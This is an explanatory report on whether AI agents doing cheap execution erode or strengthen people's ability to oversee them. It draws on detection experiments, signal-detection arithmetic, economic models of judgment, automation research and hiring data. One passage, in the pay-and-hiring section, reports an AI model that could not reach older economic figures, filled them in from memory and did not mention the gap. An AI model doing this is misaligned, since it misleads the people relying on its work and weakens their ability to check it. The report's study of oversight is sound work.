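# Does cheap AI execution strengthen or weaken people's ability to oversee it?

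## What oversight skill consists of and how it is measured

Oversight skill is the ability to specify a task for an AI, follow its progress, detect and diagnose errors in the result, and correct them or take over. Oversight has become a large part of some jobs with the arrival of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. In software, agents now write much of the code that people used to type, and engineers spend more of the day telling agents what to build and checking the results. People disagree about how this affects engineers' oversight skill. Some think cheap machine execution (producing the work itself) makes human judgment more valuable. Others think people acquire that judgment by doing the work and lose it once they hand the work over.

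Suppose an engineer maintains a billing service in Go, a language they know well but have not written by hand for a year. An agent delivers a change of about 400 lines that adds refunds. The tests pass, the agent's summary is clear, and the engineer scrolls through the files, sees nothing odd and approves. If the code sometimes fails to subtract a refund, customers will get wrong bills. Could the engineer have caught that bug a year ago, and could they catch it now with more time or more suspicion? Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use agents at work. One, who had lost a good deal of time over a change about as small as a font size, described having a "very surface level" understanding of code that an agent had written.

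### The parts of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which a person monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. That fits a radiologist who checks a scanner's findings. Oversight of agents starts earlier, because someone has to tell the agent what to do. The developers in the interviews set limits on the agent beforehand, drafted plans with it and reviewed the output at the end. They seldom watched it work and relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run.

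For the billing change, specifying means deciding what should happen when a refund exceeds the original charge. Monitoring means following the agent while it works. Detecting means noticing that a balance is wrong, and diagnosing means finding the line of code responsible and understanding why it causes the error. Correcting means fixing that line, or discarding the change and writing a new one.

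Correcting code by hand is execution. Diagnosing is close to it, since programmers also have to trace values through their own code when it fails. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, rank debugging, reading code and understanding the concepts behind a tool as more important for supervising an AI than remembering syntax. An engineer who forgets the order of a function's arguments therefore loses little of the skill needed for oversight. It matters more if an engineer stops checking for ignored errors in Go, where functions return errors as ordinary values that the calling code can silently ignore, because a reviewer needs to catch them. Monitoring resembles execution least. Specifying varies in how closely it resembles execution. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when planning with the agent stalled, the solution was to write the core of the code by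 hand and give it to the agent.

Detecting is the skill that is hard to place, and *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) helps. In its experiment, 36 people were given short Python tasks to complete with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a seeded (deliberately planted) error that passed the visible checks. One of these errors, a billing function that ignored refunds, was nearly the same as the engineer's problem. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose it. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

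There were 71 such cases with a usable outcome. In 65 of them, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum. In 40 the checking addressed a risk raised by the task's requirements, in 35 it produced evidence that revealed the fault, in 30 the participant understood that evidence, and in 26 the participant fixed the fault. Participants fixed the fault by other routes in two more cases, for a total of 28. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never ran a relevant check, so most failures came from not knowing where to look.

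Writing a certain kind of code seems likely to teach people where it tends to break. The experiment gives this some support. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the seeded errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, whereas experience with agents made no detectable difference. But the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and people who write better code may differ in other ways too.

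### Value, amount and use

The market value of oversight skill, the amount of it that people have, and how well they use it on a given day can move in opposite directions, though arguments often conflate them. If fewer engineers can diagnose a fault in Go, the ones who still can may earn more because the skill has become scarcer. Evidence on market value is thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a shift of the human role toward specification, verification and oversight shows up in experiments but hardly at all so far in labor-market data.

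The gap between having a skill and using it is easier to see. Dissanayake and colleagues ran their tasks in two rounds and showed participants their results in between. Participants fixed 28% of the seeded errors in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before, but they aimed the checks better and read the results more accurately. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the set-up, but participants could not have learned much Python during the session. Much of what looked like missing skill in the first round was probably skill that people had and did not apply. One participant admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

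The same distinction applies to the word "deskilling". *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) first defines it as a reduction in the skill a task requires, which bears on the value of the skill, then uses it for the gradual erosion of a doctor's own reasoning. Here, deskilling has the second sense, a person's loss, through disuse, of a skill they once had. Never-skilling is the failure to form a skill because a machine did the work from the start, and mis-skilling is learning the machine's errors. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) lists all three as risks of handing complex clinical reasoning to AI.

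The engineer who has spent a year away from Go is at risk of deskilling, while a graduate who joined last month and has only produced Go through an agent is at risk of never-skilling. Either could become mis-skilled if the agent habitually ignores errors and they come to think that this is how Go is normally written. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes mis-skilling as a flawed competence that passes for real learning, which suggests that mis-skilled people will be slow to notice it.

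Deskilling and never-skilling require different evidence. To show deskilling, a researcher needs an earlier measurement of the same people, or at least of very similar people. Never-skilling leaves no earlier level to compare with, so the researcher needs a second group who learned without the machine. Experienced people can also be never-skilled. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience can still meet a condition for which they have only a weak mental pattern, or none. A senior engineer is in the same position if their team adopts a new language and they leave the coding to an agent from the first day.

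### Sensitivity and the alarm threshold

A reviewer who starts to miss more errors may have become worse at telling faulty work from sound work, or less willing to flag errors. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

In the model, every item under review arouses some amount of suspicion. Faulty items arouse more on average, but the two distributions overlap, so some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in units of their spread. The alarm threshold, written c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between those averages; a positive c means that the reviewer needs more suspicion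 than the midpoint before calling something an error. Let H be the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags and F the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. The formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out for the case where both distributions have the same spread, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve (a share of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1).

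Suppose the engineer used to flag 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones:

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

c = −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22

After a year with a reliable agent, the engineer flags 60% of faulty changes and 4% of sound ones:

d′ = 0.25 − (−1.75) = 2.00

c = −½ (0.25 − 1.75) = 0.75

The share of errors that get through has doubled, from 20% to 40%, while sensitivity has barely moved. The engineer would catch 62% of faulty changes with the old sensitivity and the new threshold, and 78% with the new sensitivity and the old threshold. The threshold therefore accounts for about 18 of the 20 percentage points lost. A refresher course in Go would do little for this engineer, because they can still tell good code from bad nearly as well as before.

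Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is the usual summary statistic, and it would hide the problem. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. The engineer used to catch 40 of them and raise 95 false alarms, but now catches 30 and raises 38 false alarms. Accuracy has risen from 89.5% to 94.2%, so a manager who tracks it would see an improvement, even though the engineer now misses 20 faulty changes instead of 10.

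The engineer's higher threshold for rejecting the agent's changes might be justified. The best threshold depends on how common faults are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the agent improved over the year so that the odds of a faulty change fell to a bit over a third of what they were, and the relative harm of misses and false alarms stayed the same, the higher threshold is about as well placed as the old one was. If the fault rate did not change, the engineer has drifted toward automation bias, which means following a machine's output despite having enough evidence to reject it.

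There is experimental evidence that a person's threshold can shift without a significant change in sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time required less evidence to declare a theme present than those without AI, but neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not protect them from the shift in threshold. Word puzzles are very different from code review, so the result mainly shows that such a shift can occur in practice.

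### Three kinds of test

Asking people whether they can oversee a machine is not a reliable way to find out. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores, and found a correlation of 0.055, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the Python experiment, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had failed to fix the fault. Oversight skill therefore has to be measured by testing performance, and there are three kinds of test.

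A test of unaided performance measures how well people do a task without AI. Hospitals can compare endoscopists' results with the AI switched off, and Shen and Tamkin gave programmers a quiz without AI after they had learned a new code library with or without its help. With the right comparison group, such a test can show deskilling or never-skilling in execution. It measures oversight only indirectly, because an engineer who writes Go slowly and clumsily after a year away might still spot a missing refund, while one who writes it fluently might never open the file. Shen and Tamkin's quiz came closer to measuring oversight by leaving out code writing and asking about debugging, reading and concepts, but people answering a quiz question know there is something to find. A single session also cannot show whether a skill is gone or would come back after a few days of practice.

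Testing whether people detect errors in AI output is closer to the reviewer's job. The researcher mixes seeded errors with sound work and records both what people flag and what they wrongly flag. Both numbers are necessary because a catch rate alone, such as 28 out of 71, cannot separate sensitivity from threshold. The score also depends heavily on which errors the researcher picks. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of seeded errors fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Faults are also usually far more common in the test than at work. In that experiment, the agent's first attempt was wrong in two tasks out of three. People who expect faults lower their threshold, so a laboratory test may estimate sensitivity fairly but make people seem readier to flag errors than they are at work.

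Small studies can also miss a slow loss of skill, even when they detect a large shift in caution. If someone measured the engineer twice, each time on 50 faulty changes and 950 sound ones, the fall in d′ from 2.12 to 2.00 would be less than half its standard error, while the rise in the threshold would be more than three times its standard error.

In a test of performance after takeover, the machine fails or stops partway and the person has to finish. This is harder than working unaided from the start, because the person must first understand a situation that the machine created, possibly under time pressure. For example, an agent might move half of the customer records to a new billing format and then stall. To recover, the person must know what the agent was doing, diagnose the problem and carry out some of the work, all in one episode. Takeover tests therefore come closest to the emergencies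 for which organizations keep a human overseer, but it is not possible to tell from a bad result alone which ability failed. A pilot who recovers late may have noticed late or flown badly. Giving the same people an unaided test helps to separate these causes, since someone who performs well alone and badly after a takeover probably lost track of the situation. Takeover tests also depend on surprise, and people who have been through one staged failure expect the next, so each person provides very few observations.

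None of the three kinds measures specifying. Verí reviewed 24 empirical publications and found no validated test of individuals that covers the whole job of controlling an agent: limiting its scope and permissions, recovering from a bad state, keeping review independent, and demanding evidence that the work is finished. Some existing instruments cover parts of it.

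## The view that cheap execution makes human judgment more valuable

Economists call two things complements when more of one raises the value of the other, as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*. They split a decision into prediction, which gives each possible outcome a probability, and judgment, which gives each outcome a value. An estimate that the refund code in the engineer's billing change will fail for one customer in 500 is a prediction. Deciding whether that is bad enough to hold back the release is judgment. Once machines supply such estimates at almost no cost, a firm can make many more decisions, and somebody has to decide what the outcomes of each one are worth.

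Judgment in this sense is narrower than oversight skill. It covers much of specifying what the AI should do, as well as deciding whether to accept a flawed result or send it back, but it doesn't include the ability to notice errors. An engineer can know exactly how much harm a wrong bill does and still fail to notice one.

On this view, who gains from AI depends on what separates good workers from mediocre ones. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a study of call centers in which AI suggestions raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% among novice and low-skilled workers, with little change among the best. They argue this is because good call-center workers are mainly good at predicting which reply will help the customer, which the AI can also predict. They expect the reverse in work such as medical diagnosis, scientific research and strategic planning, where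 judgment sets people apart.

A fuller model appears in work by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, which takes its title from Steve Jobs's phrase for the computer. A worker improves a product in rounds. In each round the worker spots something worth improving with probability γ, makes the improvement and gains a net benefit M. The first time nothing comes to mind, the work stops. In the simplest version, the expected value of the whole job is

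V = γM / (1 − γ)

A tool such as design software raises M by reducing the effort each improvement takes. Someone who spots the next improvement half the time makes one improvement on average, so raising M by one unit adds one unit of value. At 80%, the average rises to four improvements, so the same increase adds four units. Agrawal and colleagues call the ability to spot improvements opportunity judgment and prove that it always complements the tool.

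They prove less about payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do with a result, or recognizing that a piece of work does its job. Of the two kinds of judgment, this one is closer to reviewing, so it matters more for oversight. A better tool leads people to make less effort of their own, since extra effort now adds less. If their effort falls far enough, the finished work succeeds no more often than before, and skill at exploiting successes becomes no more valuable. In one version of the model, the better tool and the reduced effort cancel exactly. The theory therefore implies that seeing what to build becomes more valuable, but implies the same for reviewing only if people keep up enough effort.

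### Whether judgment also improves

Proponents also claim that people get better at judging when they no longer have to do the execution themselves. An engineer who used to write one change a day might now direct agents through five. The engineer then makes five times as many decisions about what to ask for and what to accept, and with fast tests learns the same afternoon how some of them turned out.

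Simple arithmetic gives this claim some support. If the engineer sees five times as many changes per hour when supervising, they need to learn only a fifth as much from each one as from a change written by hand to build skill just as fast. The learning rate of supervising (the skill built in an hour of supervising, relative to an hour of execution) would then be 1, and the engineer would learn no less by handing over the typing.

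But people learn little from a case unless they find out whether they were right. The refund bug passes its tests, so if it surfaces at all, it does so when a customer complains months later, after the engineer has approved hundreds of other changes. Faster feedback is realistic for faults that a test or a crash reveals within minutes, but those faults need a human reviewer least.

Some evidence suggests that experienced people do learn this way. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Graduate Premium* (2026) describes a field experiment, led by the MIT economist David Autor, in which patent lawyers trained with an AI assistant and later worked without it. The senior lawyers kept their gains, but the junior lawyers, who still have the most judgment to develop, on average did not.

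In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu hope to solve the juniors' problem with "synthetic practice", exercises with AI meant to build experience. An MIT Sloan press release about their work, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), suggests this could compress years of experience into months. This is a forecast, and it concerns practice in which learners do the task themselves, so it offers little support for the idea that supervising is enough.

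### A rising price for a shrinking skill

Catalini and colleagues also put the economic claim into a form that one can calculate with. They divide work by whether a metric can capture its quality. Work that a metric can capture counts as execution, and people and agents compete to do it. Steering and checking that no metric captures make up the other part, here called judgment. The two combine as

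effective labor = (judgment capacity)^(1−α) × (execution capacity)^α

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of execution. Judgment capacity is itself a product: the experience that people have accumulated, times the hours they spend steering and checking. An hour from a veteran therefore counts for more than an hour from a novice.

The marginal value of judgment is the extra output from a small additional unit of judgment, and it determines the price of judgment in a competitive market. For this formula, it equals (1 − α) × (execution / judgment)^α. The table gives its value for α = 0.5, with effective labor treated as output.

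| Situation | Judgment | Execution | Output | Marginal value of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Execution becomes cheap | 4 | 16 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Judgment then halves | 2 | 16 | 5.7 | 1.41 |
| Reviewers can also verify only half as much agent work | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |

The second row shows the optimists' case. Execution quadruples while people's judgment stays the same, and both output and the marginal value of judgment double. In the third row, people lose half their judgment. Output drops by almost 30%, but the marginal value of judgment rises again because judgment is scarcer. The marginal value of judgment can therefore rise while people's judgment declines, and here the decline causes part of the rise.

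A firm could easily miss the loss. Suppose reviewers work the same hours throughout, so that judgment halves only because they lose skill. Each hour of their work then supplies half as much judgment, but each unit of judgment earns nearly three times its original price, so hourly pay is 41% higher than before the agents arrived. Output is also 41% higher. A manager comparing the first row with the third would see better-paid reviewers and a more productive firm, and would have no obvious reason to check whether the reviewers had lost skill.

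In the last row, an agent's work counts only if people can verify it, a condition that Catalini and colleagues attach to execution. Suppose agents produce 32 units of work and reviewers can verify half, which gives the 16 units in the second row. If the loss of skill also halves the share that reviewers can verify, only 8 units count. Output then falls back to 4, its level before agents, although the marginal value of judgment is still double what it was then.

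The marginal value of judgment rises less when execution can more easily replace it. Catalini and colleagues chose this formula partly because it is easy to work with, and it fixes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 1. With an elasticity of 2, the same jump in execution would raise the marginal value of judgment from 0.5 to only 0.75. If execution could replace judgment perfectly, that value would not change.

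Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) makes an argument similar to the move from the second row to the third. It attributes today's productivity gains mainly to experts who built their judgment before AI existed, and warns that the gains may not last once those experts leave, because firms are hiring fewer juniors who could replace them.

### Pay and hiring

If cheap execution has made judgment more valuable, employers should be paying more for it or competing harder for people who have it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports stronger demand for such people. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, he said the company wants very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

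The headline goes further than Clark did elsewhere. On the podcast Odd Lots in June 2026 (available as The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*), Clark described a barbell, with more senior people at one end and early-career people who know the AI tools well at the other. Some teams were hiring slightly fewer young people than before.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said on the same podcast that the company now tests applicants less on doing an analysis and more on directing a model and evaluating its work. To illustrate the skill being tested, he described a case in which Claude, Anthropic's model, was assembling economic data and could not reach the figures from before 2019. It filled them in from memory and did not mention the problem. McCrory thought a reviewer without a feel for such data might well miss this.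 Anthropic sells the tool that is supposed to make experts more valuable, so its executives are not neutral, but a change in how the company interviews applicants is better evidence than a general claim about the value of expertise.

The company's usage data support the same conclusion, up to a limit. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand. One instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Expertise therefore seems to increase what the agent delivers, but most of the benefit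 comes from reaching a competent level. However, the ratings depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so the model may have rated some users as more expert because their sessions went well.

National statistics give weaker evidence that human judgment earns a premium. The best-known payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), used records from the payroll company ADP up to September 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of experienced workers held steady while that of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms. Employers adjusted mainly through the number of people they employed and much less through pay, and they did not generally bid up experienced workers' pay.

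AI exposure is associated with higher wage growth in occupations that reward experience most. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis, Davis found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 US occupations as a whole. But the relationship varied with the gap between experienced and entry-level pay in each occupation. Where that gap was near the top of the range, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with wage growth about 0.2 percentage points higher. Where experience earned nothing extra, the same increase was associated with growth 0.28 points lower. The complement view predicts this pattern, but the effects are small compared with average wage growth, which ran 2.2 points above its pre-pandemic trend.

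Average pay can also rise without anybody getting a raise. Davis reports that weekly wages in computer systems design grew by 16.7% after fall 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally, while employment in the sector fell by 5%. If a team has two seniors on $200,000 and two juniors on $100,000, and one junior leaves and is not replaced, average pay rises by 11% even though nobody's pay has changed. Some of the wage growth in exposed sectors may come from losing junior staff in this way.

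A newer result complicates the idea that the most experienced people gain most. According to SmarterArticles, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero found in October 2026 that the wage gain from an extra year of schooling had fallen by about 7% in highly exposed US occupations. The gain from an extra year of experience had risen for people with less than about 18 years of experience and fallen for those with more. This fits fairly well with Anthropic's finding that competence matters a lot and mastery not much more, but less well with Clark's hiring of veterans for their intuition.

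Demand for experienced workers seems to have grown. EconoTimes' *Companies Investing in AI Favor Experienced Workers as Newcomer Opportunities Narrow* (2026) reported in December that US employers had posted more openings for them over the past year. The Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *신입 대신 AI, 몸값 뛰는 베테랑”…美고연차 구인공고 1년새 18% 급증*, put the increase at 18% and linked rising pay for veterans to the need for people who can review work and set strategy. Smith (2026), in *The AI wage premium hit 62%*, contrasts the consultancy PwC's widely quoted estimate of a 62% wage premium with an analysis by the investment firm Apollo of 321 US occupations, in which pay growth in AI-exposed jobs was falling behind. PwC's estimate has less to do with judgment, because the premium is for jobs that ask for AI skills by name and so rewards familiarity with the tools as much as the ability to tell whether their output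 is good.

Most of these figures use experience as a proxy for judgment, and none measures how well people oversee AI. They make a modest premium on experience plausible in occupations where experience already earned one.

### If agents acquire judgment themselves

The complement argument assumes that judgment stays with people, which Catalini and colleagues doubt. They argue that agents that search through combinations of known ideas can already spot opportunities, and that agents that simulate consequences will soon work out which action suits which situation. Those are the two kinds of judgment in the bicycle model. When someone turns a check into a reliable metric, such as an automated test for refunds, the check becomes execution, which an agent can do. Experts speed this up when they write down what they know in a form that can train a model, which Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's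 curse.

Agrawal and colleagues offer a reason to expect people to stay involved. They say a fully automated system relies on judgment fixed in advance, so it adapts less well to unusual cases than a person using the same tool. Small shortfalls also compound. A worker who spots the next improvement 80% of the time makes four on average. A system that is 90% as good at spotting improvements finds the next one 72% of the time and averages 2.6. If it also gets value from its improvements only 90% as often as the worker does, it delivers 58% of the worker's value, before costs. In this model, better tools can make firms less inclined to automate completely, because they also make the person whom full automation would replace more productive.

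That reply weakens as the shortfall shrinks. At 1% instead of 10%, the automated system delivers 94% of the worker's value, and a modest cost saving would make it the better choice. The premise also fits agents less well than earlier software, because an agent can revise its plan when something unexpected happens. In Anthropic's sessions, the agent already made about 30% of the decisions about what to do, and people made the rest. Clark said in June 2026 that agents without a researcher's direction tended to pursue formulaic ideas, but McCrory expected models to have better intuitions about economic research soon.

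Catalini and colleagues instead argue that people are valuable because trustworthy checking, and the hours to do it, are scarce. Someone who can recognize good work on sight can check what one agent produces, but not what a hundred agents produce at once. In their view, having AI check AI does not fully relieve the shortage, because the checker may share the blind spots of the agent that did the work. This argument is better than the one from human flexibility because it holds even if agents judge as well as people do in most cases. But it does not show that human checkers will always be needed, since the part of the work that is hard to measure keeps shrinking. It also depends on a supply of people whose checking is worth paying for, and Catalini and colleagues believe that such people get their experience largely from the routine execution that agents are taking over.

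## The view that people learn to oversee work by doing it

People worried about how checkers would get their experience long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and a human operator stood by. Bainbridge argued that operators could do their remaining job only if they were still running the process by hand. Anthropic has called the coding version of this problem the "paradox of supervision".

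### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, which tend to include the hardest cases, and must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. By then something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

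Meanwhile the operator has stopped practicing. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas beginners overshoot the target and swing back and forth around it. Bainbridge argued that an expert may perform like a beginner again after a long time monitoring. The expert also finds it hard to interpret a bad reading, which could come from a fault in the plant or from a correction they just misjudged. An engineer who patches an agent's refund code after a year without writing Go could face the same problem when a test fails.

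Knowledge fades as well. People remember what they use often, and Bainbridge compared unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over from a computer immediately doesn't have time to do this.

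Monitoring a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should decide whether the computer is right.

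These losses may stay hidden for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that former manual operators supervised the automated plants of the time and were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Better automation makes this worse because operators get less practice at stepping in when alarms are rare, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. Pay is a poor guide to the problem, since operators reduced to monitoring would insist on high wages as the last sign of their old status.

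Some of this applies poorly to software. An engineer can usually hold back a suspicious change and take a day to understand it, while a plant operator may have minutes. The half-hour limit applies to waiting for rare events, but a reviewer is kept busy opening one change after another. The points about knowledge apply better, because diagnosing a wrong balance requires a working understanding of the code. But Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on a handful of studies, and it doesn't estimate how fast such knowledge fades or how much of it people retain by supervising.

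### A formula for gaining and losing skill

Catalini and colleagues express a similar idea as an equation for how a person's skill changes over time:

dS/dt = δ · Tₑ^γ · (Tₘ + σ·T_sim)^(1−γ) − d·S

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The person's stock of skill |
| dS/dt | How fast that stock grows or shrinks |
| Tₑ | Time spent on formal study |
| Tₘ | Time spent on execution |
| T_sim | Time spent on practice meant for learning, such as simulation |
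| σ | How closely such practice resembles real work, from 0 to 1 |
| γ | The weight of theory relative to practice, between 0 and 1 |
| δ | How readily study and practice turn into skill |
| d | The rate at which skill fades |

The first part of the equation is what the person gains, and the second is what they lose. The equation multiplies study by practice, so neither achieves much alone. Bainbridge likewise thought people would understand and remember little of what they heard in class unless they also did practical exercises. Catalini and colleagues give two reasons why doing work teaches people to check it. Real work goes wrong in ways theory does not predict, and juniors who work beside experts learn which details the experts look at and which they ignore.

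If a person's hours stay constant, skill settles at the level where gains equal losses:

S* = (δ/d) · Tₑ^γ · (Tₘ + σ·T_sim)^(1−γ)

Suppose an engineer goes from writing code by hand for 10 hours a week to 1 hour, studies as much as before, and does no simulated practice. With γ = 0.3, skill eventually falls to (1/10)^0.7, or about 20% of its former level. With d = 0.2 a year, half of that drop takes ln 2 / 0.2, or about 3.5 years, leaving the engineer with 60% of the old skill.

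More study would not make up for the lost practice. Even if the engineer spent the nine freed hours studying, raising weekly study from 1 hour to 10, skill would settle at only 40%.

The formula also quantifies Bainbridge's point about relying on old skills. In the table, 100% is the level that someone who does 10 hours of execution a week eventually reaches.

| Years since the change | Veteran, now 1 hour of execution | Newcomer, 1 hour of execution | Newcomer, 10 hours of execution |
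|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.5 | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 31% | 17% | 86% |
| 20 | 21% | 20% | 98% |

After 3.5 years the veteran has six times the skill of the newcomer who started after the change. A firm that judged the new way of working by its veterans' skill would overrate it.

These numbers are illustrations, because Catalini and colleagues do not estimate γ or d. They expect γ to be well below 1 for much high-stakes work, but the result depends heavily on its exact value. With γ = 0.7, the same cut in execution would leave the engineer with 50% of their former skill instead of 20%. Taken literally, the formula also implies that an engineer who stops formal study learns nothing from writing code, which is hard to believe.

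### How much supervising teaches

A bigger problem with using the equation as evidence is that it has no term for supervising, which is how the engineer spends the nine freed hours. Elsewhere in the model, those hours add to judgment capacity and to the knowledge that makes automation cheaper, so checking helps train the machine without teaching the person anything. Because the equation assumes that supervising does nothing to maintain skill, it cannot be used to show that supervisors lose theirs.

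Adding supervising time, T_sup, to the practice input makes the assumption visible:

practice input = Tₘ + σ·T_sim + ρ·T_sup

The term ρ·T_sup is this report's addition to Catalini and colleagues' model, where ρ is how fast people learn by supervising relative to executing. Setting ρ = 0 gives their original equation.

If an engineer spends 1 hour executing and 9 hours supervising, and ρ = 0.5, the practice input is 5.5 hours instead of 10, and skill settles at about 66% of its former level. At ρ = 0.1 it settles at 31%. Keeping 80% of the old skill requires a ρ of about 0.7. At ρ = 1 the engineer's skill stays the same, and at higher values it rises, reaching about 130% of its old level at ρ = 1.5.

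The first two views disagree mainly about the size of ρ. People who think judgment improves once machines do the execution need ρ to be around 1 or higher, while those who think judgment comes from doing the work need it to be well below 1. Bainbridge writes that an operator's knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", but this doesn't settle the matter, because a supervisor who finds out how each decision turned out also gets feedback.

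How much people learn from supervising probably depends on how they do it. An engineer who only skims and approves changes learns almost nothing. But an engineer who works out what the balance should be after a full refund, then traces the code to see whether it produces that balance, is practicing diagnosis and might learn nearly as much in an hour as from writing code. This kind of checking is slow, and a firm that wants five times as many changes a day may not allow time for it.

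A person's ρ may also vary with the skill and with their experience. Directing agents is direct practice at specifying, but it may do little to improve diagnosing. Newcomers may learn less from supervising than veterans do because they have less knowledge to help them interpret what they see. If so, the newcomer in the table would gain less from the extra term than the veteran.

### The missing junior loop

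If ρ is low, one engineer's skill declines slowly. An occupation could lose its supply of skilled people altogether, through what Catalini and colleagues call the missing junior loop. It starts when agents do entry-level work for less than a junior's wage. That work used to cover juniors' wages while they learned from it, so a firm that still wants to train them must now pay for the training separately. If firms don't, fewer people become experts. In the model, experts check work faster than novices, so checking becomes more expensive as experts become scarcer, and people can afford to verify a smaller share of what agents produce.

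A single firm has little reason to pay for training juniors, because its competitors can hire them once they are skilled.

The loop can occur even if firms keep hiring juniors, because juniors could learn less if seniors now give the small tasks to an agent. Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI often makes senior engineers faster and better but can harm younger workers, who benefit from collaborating with experts.

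Most of the available evidence concerns hiring, though. Jane Wu, who co-wrote the skill equation, presented the loop at a California state senator's town hall in July 2026. Her slides, *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026), end the loop with "No one left who can check the machines" and cite a 16% relative fall in early-career hiring. The number matches the earlier result from ADP payroll records, but that result measured how many young people had jobs, which also depends on how many leave.

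### Entry-level hiring in exposed jobs

In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the payroll study to June 2026. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other occupations. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The 19% figure is not directly comparable with the older 16% figure, which adjusts for changes at each firm.

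Experienced workers again showed no such gap. Among young people, the gap came from employers hiring fewer of them into exposed occupations, since the rate at which they left or lost those jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. One would expect this if agents were taking over entry-level work.

The kind of AI use also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing tasks over was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for 22-to-25-year-olds, and the difference was smaller for older workers. Working with AI was associated with slightly higher growth for people over 40. Employment of mid-career and senior workers also grew faster in occupations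 that rely on knowledge gained through practice, even after accounting for education.

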